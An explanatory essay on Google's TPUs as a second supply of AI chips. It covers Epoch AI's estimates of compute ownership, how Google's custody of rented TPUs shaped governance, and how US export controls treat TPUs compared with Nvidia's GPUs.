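# Google's TPUs as a second AI chip supply: what they change for compute governance

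## Why AI chips can be governed, and how large Google's share has become

Compute governance means using control over computing power, chiefly AI chips and data centres, to monitor, limit or direct the development of AI. Governments already do this. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and some states build computing capacity at home or subsidise it for users outside the big technology companies. For years, compute governance in effect concerned only the chips of one American company, Nvidia. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are now a second supply, large enough to train leading models.

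### The case for governing chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the basic argument for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though they credit Tim Hwang with an early version of it in 2018. They start from the data, algorithms and compute that a developer needs to build a model. Once somebody has published data or algorithms, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall the copies, whereas a chip is a physical object that others can't use while one user occupies it. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of chips that make them a practical means of governing AI.

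AI chips are detectable in the quantities needed to train a leading model. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, in a building that can cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show which model is running in a building. To find that out, a regulator needs the owner's records.

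Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has them can keep others from using them. To run a computation, a developer must either possess chips or rent time on them from a company that does. In both cases the holder decides who can use the chips and can cut off access by disconnecting them from the network. Custody (physical possession and day-to-day operation) therefore matters a great deal, often more than legal title.

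AI chips can also be measured in ways that researchers' talent cannot. An inspector can count the chips, and each model has a known speed, memory and bandwidth.

The last property is the concentration of the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds. Chip design is also concentrated, and Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at more than 90 per cent. That market excludes TPUs, so the figure overstates how much AI as a whole depended on Nvidia.

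Sastry and colleagues name three ways a government could use compute to govern AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. For instance, cloud companies could report large training runs, or states could keep an international registry of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what, whether by subsidising some projects, withholding chips from others or slowing the whole field down. Enforcement means acting against those who break the rules. The proposals for enforcement are more speculative. They include physical limits on how many chips can connect to one another, and arrangements that prevent a risky training run from starting until several parties consent.

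The 19 authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they acknowledge the weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some dangerous specialised models never needed much. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build an independent supply, and a badly designed scheme could invade privacy or concentrate power. The argument for governing chips is strongest for the development of large models. Once a model is trained, a copy runs on comparatively few chips, so tracking every copy through hardware is close to impossible.

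### What a TPU is

Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once. Around 2010 to 2012, AI researchers began using this parallelism to train neural networks. The data-centre GPUs that Nvidia and AMD sell today still contain thousands of small programmable cores, but they also have circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time.

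Google built the TPU around that one operation. Its main component is a large grid of multipliers that work in step, each passing its result to the next, so the chip uses less time and energy fetching data from memory. The TPU is less flexible as a result and relies heavily on Google's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, to plan the work in advance. Google also connects TPUs through its own network into pods, groups of chips that work as one machine. These differences matter to an engineer moving a model from one kind of chip to the other, but they matter less for governance, because both kinds can train and run large models.

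Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, which manufactures them. This is according to the *Methodology* for chip-sales data published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Google's role as a second chip designer has therefore not added a second manufacturer.

To be of much use to an AI company, a chip has to be part of an accelerator stack, which also includes the networking, compiler and software for training and running large models. A stack counts as mature here if developers have trained frontier models on it, companies other than its maker rely on it, and it is manufactured in volume. Several firms sell or build AI chips, but few have a mature stack.

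TPUs meet all of these conditions. Google DeepMind uses them to train and run its models, including Gemini. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, named Meta as a large customer and reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a year later OpenAI said it also planned to buy them. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom started production shipments of the newest model, the TPU 8i, in its quarter to early August 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the chip as comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin or better, though Broadcom supplies the chip and so has an interest in praising it.

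Software is the weaker part of Google's TPU offering. In October 2026 Google launched TorchTPU, which adapts TPUs to PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use to write their models. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the launch as an attack on Nvidia's dominance. That Google still needed to do this suggests that moving from GPUs to TPUs had remained laborious.

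Amazon's Trainium chips are the other obvious candidate for a second stack. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were in place, equivalent to a little over 900,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion. That was about a quarter of Google's TPU capacity at the time, and Anthropic was Trainium's only large outside user.

### How much of the world's compute is Google's

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). It takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides by the same figure for an Nvidia H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. The seventh-generation TPU (TPU v7) can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

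Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million), and most of the rest was Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts the TPU share of Google's compute at around three quarters. The other hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which with Google are the largest data-centre companies) had bought mostly from Nvidia. Together with Google, they owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips.

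These are estimates, since Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI works backwards from Broadcom's accounts:

1. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Its managers have said that roughly 65 per cent of this comes from custom processors, which makes $13 billion, and analysts attribute around 90 per cent of that to Google. Google therefore spent some $12 billion on TPUs.
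2. To find the price of a chip, Epoch AI adds up what its parts cost: the processor die, the memory, the packaging and the assembly. For a TPU v7 the sum is $4,600 to $5,500. If Broadcom keeps a gross margin of 60 per cent, the price is the cost divided by 0.4, or about $12,000.
3. Spending divided by the average price gives the number of chips, once Epoch AI has assumed a mix of TPU generations for each quarter. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median.

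Each step of the estimate is uncertain. One research firm put the price of a TPU v7 at $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's figure, while others came out near $12,000. For computing power, the assumed mix of chip generations matters most. In Epoch AI's data, a TPU v5e is worth about 0.2 H100e and costs Google around $2,700, while its successor, the v6e, is worth 0.93 H100e and costs about $4,100. The v6e therefore provides about three times as much computing power per dollar. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches production to new generations faster than it had thought. According to its *Changelog*, this revision raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36 per cent, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 per cent. "A quarter of the world's compute" is therefore a rough estimate of Google's holding.

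The H100e rating is based on chip specifications, and two chips with the same rating can still differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. The totals count chips once suppliers have delivered them, though a data centre may then need weeks or months to install them.

Google's holding has grown quickly since then. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (November 2026), Somala and You estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. That was about 65 per cent more chips than in the second quarter, and twice the computing power. The third-quarter shipments equalled half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

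A regulator would be unwise to rely on chip counts alone, because chips differ in power. Epoch AI estimated about 780,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, with a capacity of 0.8 million H100e. A year later the number of TPUs was nearly the same, but the chips were two and a half times as powerful.

Google supplied about a fifth of new AI compute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia supplied about 2.4 million H100 equivalents out of a little under 4 million. Epoch AI's last published share for Nvidia, from data ending in late 2025, is "over 60%" of total compute. TPU shipments then grew 2.5-fold in a year, but Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the market kept to that trend, Google's share of new compute in late 2026 was still near a fifth. It would be higher if overall growth has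 slowed, for which Epoch AI finds some evidence, though none that is statistically significant. Nvidia was between chip generations at the time. It had begun to ship its Rubin chips but had booked no sales of them by the end of its quarter in July.

Some analysts expect a larger change. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports one such forecast. Meeting it might require Google to use Intel's factories as well. The forecast is for the number of chips, which tracks computing power only loosely, as the TPU figures for 2025 and 2026 show.

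### Owning chips and using them

Google's quarter is the share of the world's AI compute that it owns, not the share of AI work that it does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented capacity to the cloud company that rents it out, so Google's 5 million H100e include the chips on which DeepMind trains Gemini, those that run Google's search and advertising, and those that Anthropic and other customers rent. Nobody outside Google knows the proportions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest users of compute, own very little of what they use. Epoch AI estimates compute by user separately, with a different method. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the estimate for OpenAI starts from the megawatts of data-centre capacity the company has added.

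Customs records and production data suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But companies can rent machines in other countries, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it. The 5 per cent figure for Chinese ownership excludes any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

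These distinctions used to be easy to overlook with TPUs, because Google owned the chips, housed them and decided who could use them. Epoch AI still counted every TPU as Google's in its figures for 2025. It says in its *Methodology* for chip ownership that it will revisit this practice now that Broadcom is selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### Four claims for a second stack

People who see TPUs as a gain for compute governance make four claims. The first is that TPUs stay out of China, in data centres run by Google or its partners, whereas the known smuggling cases involve Nvidia's chips. The second is that it is easier to verify who uses a TPU, because the user is either a cloud customer with an account or one of a few large buyers, and Google can establish who they are before supplying them. The third is that Google is an American company subject to American law, so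 export controls on its chips would give Washington more leverage over foreign AI developers than it has through Nvidia alone. The fourth is that a government with two suppliers depends less on either one's cooperation, particularly Nvidia's.

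## 2015 to 2024: TPUs could be rented but not bought

The claim that TPUs stay with known holders comes from a period when Google sold none of its data-centre TPUs. Google began using them in its own data centres in 2015. From 2018 others could rent them through Google's cloud service, but not buy them. That changed in late 2025, when Google began supplying TPUs to other companies' data centres, but the claims about where TPUs are and who uses them both rest largely on the earlier arrangement.

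### From Google's own chip to a rented service

Google began the TPU project because it projected in 2013 that it would have to double its data centres to run speech recognition if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It then designed, built and installed its own chip within 15 months (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). The chip could run trained models but not train them, so Google kept buying GPUs for training.

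TPU v2 followed in 2017 and could do both. When Google announced it, it also promised outsiders access through Google Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, and set aside 1,000 of the devices for researchers to use for free. A public trial opened on 12 February 2018. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, called it the first time a wide range of users could use a chip custom-built for machine learning.

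These users paid for time on the chips. Google charged $6.50 an hour, billed by the second, for a board of four chips, according to AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018). It offered the service only in the United States, and customers had to apply for a quota. Google later announced in *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods* that it was opening whole pods to the public as well.

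Renting out TPUs remained secondary to Google's own use of them. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 Google had built "dozens" of TPU v4 supercomputers with 4,096 chips each, and that eight of them served outside customers. Those eight held about 33,000 chips. If "dozens" means at least 24, outside customers could use at most a third of the v4 supercomputers.

From 2019, anyone could buy one kind of TPU from Google, the Edge TPU. It is a small chip that runs already trained models in cameras, sensors and similar devices. It performs about 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so matching one H100 on paper would take about 500 of them. Edge TPUs also lack the memory and fast links needed to train a large model. They therefore have no bearing on the governance of advanced AI, and "TPU" here always means the data-centre chip.

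### What custody gave Google

Google was the only buyer of the chips, so there was no list of customers to track. It controlled the chips from delivery, mounting them on its own boards and installing the boards in its own racks and data centres.

Customers rented TPUs without handling the hardware. To use TPU v4s, for example, a customer chose a location and requested a slice, which is a set of chips connected to work on one job. Google's scheduling software then looked for idle blocks of 64 chips anywhere in the pod. Optical switches connected these blocks and cut them off from the rest of the pod, so two customers sharing a pod had no network connection between their slices. The customer loaded a model and data through a virtual machine. Google metered and billed the time used, so it had to know how many chips each account was using and for how long.

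Google could end a customer's access just by stopping the job or closing the account, and could then assign the same chips to someone else. A company that sells its chips can refuse further deliveries, repairs or software updates, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip's holder can exclude others from using it. Google's power to do this was unusually complete because it was the only holder of TPUs for a decade.

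These powers belonged to Google, though, and a government could use them only if Google cooperated or the law compelled it to. Outsiders knew little about the TPU fleet. Google had no buyers to inform, so it could wait years before describing a chip in detail. It put TPU v4 into service in 2020, and the paper on it by Jouppi and colleagues came out in 2023. A company with custody of chips also learns more about the chips than about what people do with them, and how much a cloud company can learn about its users is a separate question.

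### Two ways to reach a user

In late 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Google's TPU Roadmap* (2025) still described Nvidia as selling physical GPUs and systems, and Google as selling the use of its chips through its cloud.

An Nvidia chip can change hands several times before anybody runs a model on it. Nvidia sells it to a server maker, which builds it into a server and may sell the server to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a data centre operator, which may be a neocloud, one of the newer and smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The neocloud then rents the chip to the end user. At each step, the chip or the use of it can pass to somebody Nvidia does not know about.

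| Stage | Nvidia GPU | TPU, 2015 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and assembly | Somebody could steal chips | Somebody could steal chips |
| Server maker | Could sell to a buyer Nvidia has not checked | No sale: the chips go to Google |
| Distributor | Could sell to a front company or ship to another country | No distributor |
| Data-centre operator | Could move the servers or sell them on, new or second-hand | Google is the operator |
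| End user | Could let somebody else use the rented chips | Could let somebody else use the rented chips |

Between the factory and the user, a GPU can pass through three companies, any of which could divert it, while a TPU passed only through Google. Both chips are equally vulnerable once they are rented out, because a customer can secretly pass on access without moving any hardware.

Microsoft and Amazon also run large numbers of Nvidia GPUs in their own data centres and rent out time on them, and they can schedule, bill and disconnect their customers just as Google can. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, Google bought GPUs from another firm, put them into machines of its own design and offered them to cloud customers alongside TPUs. GPUs kept in these data centres were held as securely as TPUs.

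TPUs had an advantage for compute governance because all of them could be rented but not bought. That advantage depended on Google's decision not to sell them, which Google was free to reverse. A TPU that Google sells can be diverted at the same stages as a GPU. The smuggling cases on record involve Nvidia's chips, which may be because those were the chips people could buy.

### Could anyone use a TPU elsewhere?

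A second, technical argument for TPUs is that anyone who got hold of one would have little use for it outside Google's pods. This was not true of the first generation, at least in terms of hardware. The 2015 chip came on a card for PCIe, the standard connection for adding components to a computer, and fitted into servers that Google already had.

Since TPU v2, the chip has been part of a much larger machine called a pod. Pods grew from 256 chips in 2017 to 8,960 with TPU v5p in 2023 (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026). The boards, cooling, network and software would all be obstacles to running these chips elsewhere.

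Google designs its own boards, each of which holds four TPUs. A thief who took complete boards would need to supply power and a host computer, which still connects through PCIe. Loose chips would be much harder to use, because someone would have to design a new board for them, and Google keeps the chip's internal specifications as trade secrets.

Google has cooled its training TPUs with liquid since 2018. Liquid cooling requires pumps and plumbing, but other AI chipmakers use it too, and it would not delay a state that can already build data centres.

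The network is more unusual. Each TPU has a built-in router with direct links to its neighbours, so nearby chips can exchange data without a separate switch. In a TPU v4 rack, electrical cables connect 64 chips into a four-by-four-by-four cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, and these 96 links run to 48 optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny movable mirrors direct light from one fibre into another. The switches can join 64 cubes into a pod of 4,096 chips and can bypass a failed cube. Jouppi and colleagues know of no other AI chip that uses optical circuit switches.

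A user who had the racks but not the switches could still do useful work with them. Google's v2 and v3 pods, which had up to 1,024 chips, did not use such switches. *TPU v4* reports that on one day in November 2022, 29 per cent of the slices in use were smaller than a single rack.

The same paper also describes a simulation in which only groups of eight chips were linked directly and the groups were connected through InfiniBand, a type of network that anyone can buy. Exchanging data between chips took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long, depending on the slice size and communication pattern. The authors thought training as a whole might slow down by as little as 10 per cent, because chips spend only part of their time communicating. They also expected this network to cost more and to be harder to program. A company would have good reason to avoid it, but a state that had no other way to get the chips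 could accept the extra expense and programming work.

Software is the most serious of the four obstacles. A TPU's compiler has to schedule even the movement of data between the memories on and around the chip, so it must fit the chip closely. Google also widens the instruction format with each generation and does not try to make programs compiled for an older TPU run on a newer one. Anyone with a working compiler for one generation would therefore need another for the next.

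Google has kept important parts of this software to itself. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, complain that Google had not released the source code of the TPU compiler and runtime or documented them well, and that even experienced customers could not find out why their programs failed. Research teams at Meta rented TPUs from 2020 to 2023 and wrote their programs in PyTorch, using a software layer to translate them for the TPU. Few others at the company did the same, and Meta cancelled the contracts. An unauthorised user would probably have more difficulty than Meta, which has many capable engineers and was a paying customer.

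However, a state can steal the technology it lacks. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, as the department reported in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material while preparing to start an AI company in China. According to the indictment, he took the instruction sets and internal specifications of the TPU, the designs of the chips and the machines that house them, and design documents for the software that makes many TPUs work together. This is close to what an unauthorised user would need. Ding had told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He would still have needed a working compiler and a factory able to make the chips, but the documents could have saved a capable team a lot of guesswork.

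The boards, the cooling and the network are inconveniences for a state, while the software is a real barrier that a state could probably overcome with time and stolen documents. These obstacles matter much more to an ordinary smuggler, because a smuggled TPU would have very few possible buyers. A smuggled GPU is easy to sell because it goes into a standard server and runs software that most AI engineers already know.

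Quantity would have been the biggest obstacle to taking TPUs from Google's data centres. By Epoch AI's conversion, a rack of 64 TPU v7s, the 2025 model, equals about 150 H100s. To match a cluster of 20,000 H100s, someone would have had to take more than 130 such racks, or several times as many of the older TPUs. Nobody could remove that much equipment without Google noticing. But a buyer who receives the racks legally already has the quantity, along with the boards, cooling and software.

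### Where the rented TPUs were

The 2018 trial covered only the United States, and in 2023 all the TPU v4s that Google rented out were in Oklahoma. The fuller lists of locations date from 2025 and 2026, but they still include the 2017 and 2018 chips that customers could rent in the earlier period. In October 2026, most of the entries in Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* were in the United States, with several in the Netherlands, one in Chile and two in Asia. The two in Asia were Tokyo, which had the v6e, and Changhua County in Taiwan, which had only the old v2, in units of four chips. An Indonesian-language version of the list from August 2025, *Region dan zona TPU*, also had the v5e in Singapore, marked "single-tenant", which normally means capacity set aside for one customer.

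None of these lists includes a TPU location in mainland China or Hong Kong. Google Cloud has no region on the mainland. It has one in Hong Kong, where two of the three zones offer GPUs, according to Google Cloud's general list of locations, though the machine types suggest older models. So Google offered some GPUs for rent on Chinese territory, but no TPUs. The lists don't include a reason, and they cover only what customers can rent, not the TPUs that run Google's own services.

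A Chinese company could use a TPU without having one in China. In 2019 researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company, used a Google Cloud TPU v3 to train an improved Chinese version of BERT, one of Google's early language models. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) lists the machine's memory as 128 gigabytes, the amount in four TPU v3 chips. The researchers also thank the TensorFlow Research Cloud, the Google programme that offered free use of TPUs for research.

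This was a small job, and the team released the resulting models to the public, but the technology would have allowed a larger customer to work in the same way. The later lists place the v3 only in Iowa and the Netherlands, so customs officers would have had no shipment to China to stop. Google's custody kept the chips themselves out of China, but Chinese developers' access to them depended on which customers Google accepted and what the law required of it.

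## October 2022 to mid-2026: US export limits apply to TPUs as they do to Nvidia's chips

American export law covered TPUs before Google sold any. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule defined these chips by performance, regardless of manufacturer, and a note to the definition lists tensor processing units along with GPUs.

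### How BIS defines a controlled chip

The 2022 version of the legal category, 3A090, covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800. BIS reviewed most applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless there was a strong reason to approve.

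The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing down a chip's links. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for the Chinese market. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition about links and introduced two new measures, total processing performance and performance density.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak arithmetic:

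TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the formula counts it as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way on their data sheets, so a chip's TPP is its advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers gives a TPP of 4,800, and so does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip reaches different TPPs at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the speed for dense matrices, not the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros (sparsity).

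Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could get the same computing power from many smaller chips, each below the TPP limit.

The thresholds had not changed by February 2025, when BIS reissued the full entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

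| Part of the category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters need a licence for data-centre chips in 3A090.a. For those in 3A090.b, they may be able to notify BIS in advance instead.

The change mattered for TPU v4. Google Cloud lists its peak speed as 275 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,400, too low for the 2022 control. But its die is smaller than 600 square millimetres, so its performance density is above 7.3, and 3A090.a has covered it since 2023.

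In 2023, BIS also extended the licence requirement, which had previously applied to China, to Macau, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and a further group of countries for which it would normally approve applications. The requirement now also covered companies that had their headquarters or parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, even if they operated elsewhere.

### Where each TPU falls

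Google publishes the speeds of its TPUs, so an outsider can work out their TPP. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the speed of one Ironwood chip, the seventh-generation TPU, as 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 36,912. The chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but the multiplier doubles to 16, so the TPP is the same.

The figures for the older chips come from Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* (a chip also called Trillium), *TPU v5p* and *TPU v5e*. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 and H200, but notes that its H100 figures are half as high without sparsity. The dense speed of both chips is therefore 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

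| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) × bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 × 16 | 4,400 | 1,200 |
| TPU v5e | 197 × 16 | 3,152 | 800 |
| TPU v5p | 459 × 16 | 7,344 | 2,765 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 × 16 | 14,688 | 1,638 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 4,614 × 8 | 36,912 | 7,380 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 |

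BIS counts every processing unit on a chip. Advertised speeds may leave out some minor units, so BIS's figures could be slightly higher.

All seven chips fall within 3A090. The v5e has the lowest TPP, but it would fall under 3A090.a with a die of up to about 530 square millimetres, and under 3A090.b with a larger one up to 1,970, more than twice the size of the largest processor dies. Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, is far above every threshold. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips delivers 121 exaflops on 4-bit numbers, which works out to a TPP of about 50,400 per chip.

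If Google had been selling its Trillium chips, a Chinese company would have needed a licence to buy them, as it did for Nvidia's H100s.

### The January 2026 exception for China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to users in China and Macau, if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It does not mention a TPU, but the v4, v5e, v5p and Trillium are all below both limits. Ironwood exceeds the TPP limit by 76 per cent and the memory bandwidth limit by 14 per cent.

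Case-by-case review is not approval, and an exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to get even that:

- An independent American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test chips from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm their performance. It can test a sample that it selects itself.
- The total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
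- The exports may not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese recipient must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter has to give BIS a description of these procedures and of the site's physical security.
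- The exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the recipient rents out the chips, it may not pass models trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. The presumption of denial remains for chips sent to China from any other country, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to go to the United States for testing before it went to China. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

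The KYC conditions cover the use of chips after delivery, which export controls had previously done little to restrict. But they depend on the Chinese recipient to check its own customers, and BIS has few ways to inspect a data centre in China. For TPUs in Google's own data centres, Google checks the customers.

### Exporting a chip that Google has only rented out

In its summary of the January rule, BIS describes the eligible chips as those "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". It is unclear whether Trillium met that description, since Google Cloud's customers could use it but never received a chip.

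The binding text of the rule, which doesn't repeat the phrase, bases the 50 per cent cap on the number of units the company has shipped to commercial customers in the United States since the product first went to American customers. If Google had only ever rented out a TPU model, it would have shipped none, and its cap would be zero. On the plain wording, Google could not export any chips of that model under the new policy, however many Americans had used it in the cloud.

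The text could also be read to treat Google as a US commercial customer of Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs. If Broadcom were the applicant, it could argue that every TPU it had delivered to Google's American data centres counted towards the total. The cap would then be large, although TPUs that Google installed abroad would not add to it. BIS would have to decide whether it meant "customer" to include a chip designer that buys its own chips through a contractor.

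The question matters more legally than commercially. Trillium has 93 per cent of the H200's TPP but only about a third of its memory bandwidth, and 32 gigabytes of memory compared with the H200's 141. A Chinese company that could get a licence for either would almost certainly choose the H200, which runs the software its engineers already know. The January rule therefore helped Nvidia, which had pressed Washington to let it sell in China, much more than it could help Google.

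### Chinese companies outside China

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule took the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and, for the most powerful chips, moved it into a new worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirms that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. An exporter would need a licence to ship to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for instance. The firm advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Data-centre operators that otherwise comply with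 the rules may continue to use and service chips they already have until BIS gives further notice.

Together with the January rule, this has the odd result that BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China but presumes denial if the same company wants them for a data centre in Malaysia. American officials can inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in China, which is a reason to do the opposite. But chips in China count towards the 50 per cent cap and come under the KYC conditions, and BIS has set no such terms for chips that Chinese companies hold elsewhere.

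The guidance applies to TPUs that Google sells or delivers to a Chinese-owned company. It doesn't stop that company from renting TPUs in a data centre that Google runs, because the company doesn't receive any chips.

### Does Google add leverage?

US export controls apply the same thresholds to Google's TPUs as to Nvidia's chips, so a developer refused Nvidia's chips cannot get around the controls by ordering TPUs. The case that TPUs give Washington a second point of leverage starts from this fact. If Google were outside the reach of American law, the gap in the controls would have been large, because Google supplied about a fifth of the world's new AI compute in late 2025.

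BIS can write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product or customer. Google is also American, so BIS could do this to it as easily as to Nvidia. A foreign developer that had written its software for TPUs would find it slow and expensive to move to GPUs, so Washington could put pressure on it through Google in a way that it could not through Nvidia.

This last argument is sound, but it applies to few companies so far. TPU customers such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are American, so the government can regulate them under domestic law without export controls. The argument would be stronger if large foreign developers came to depend on TPUs.

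The main objection is that Washington already had this power. BIS named TPUs in the first version of 3A090 in 2022, three years before Google began supplying them to other companies' data centres. Those sales left BIS's authority unchanged but added a second company for it to supervise, with its own customers, contracts and partners. Each chip that leaves Google's custody also adds to the number that somebody could divert.

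TPUs are better described as protecting the leverage the United States already had than as adding to it. Export controls on AI chips work only as long as the best alternatives are also controlled. Some customers who want to depend less on Nvidia will find another supplier, and it is better for US policy if they choose Google than a Chinese company. This advantage comes from Google being based in the United States, so Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs offer it too.

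### Both companies need the same factories

TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It also does much of the advanced packaging that both need, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side so that data can move between them quickly. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. An Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes of it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the HBM used in these chips.

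If any of these supplies runs short, Google and Nvidia have to compete for it, and TSMC may then make a TPU in place of a GPU. Google's success could therefore change who sells AI chips without much increasing the total number. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would stop both companies' production at once, so a government could not rely on TPUs as a backup for Nvidia's chips.

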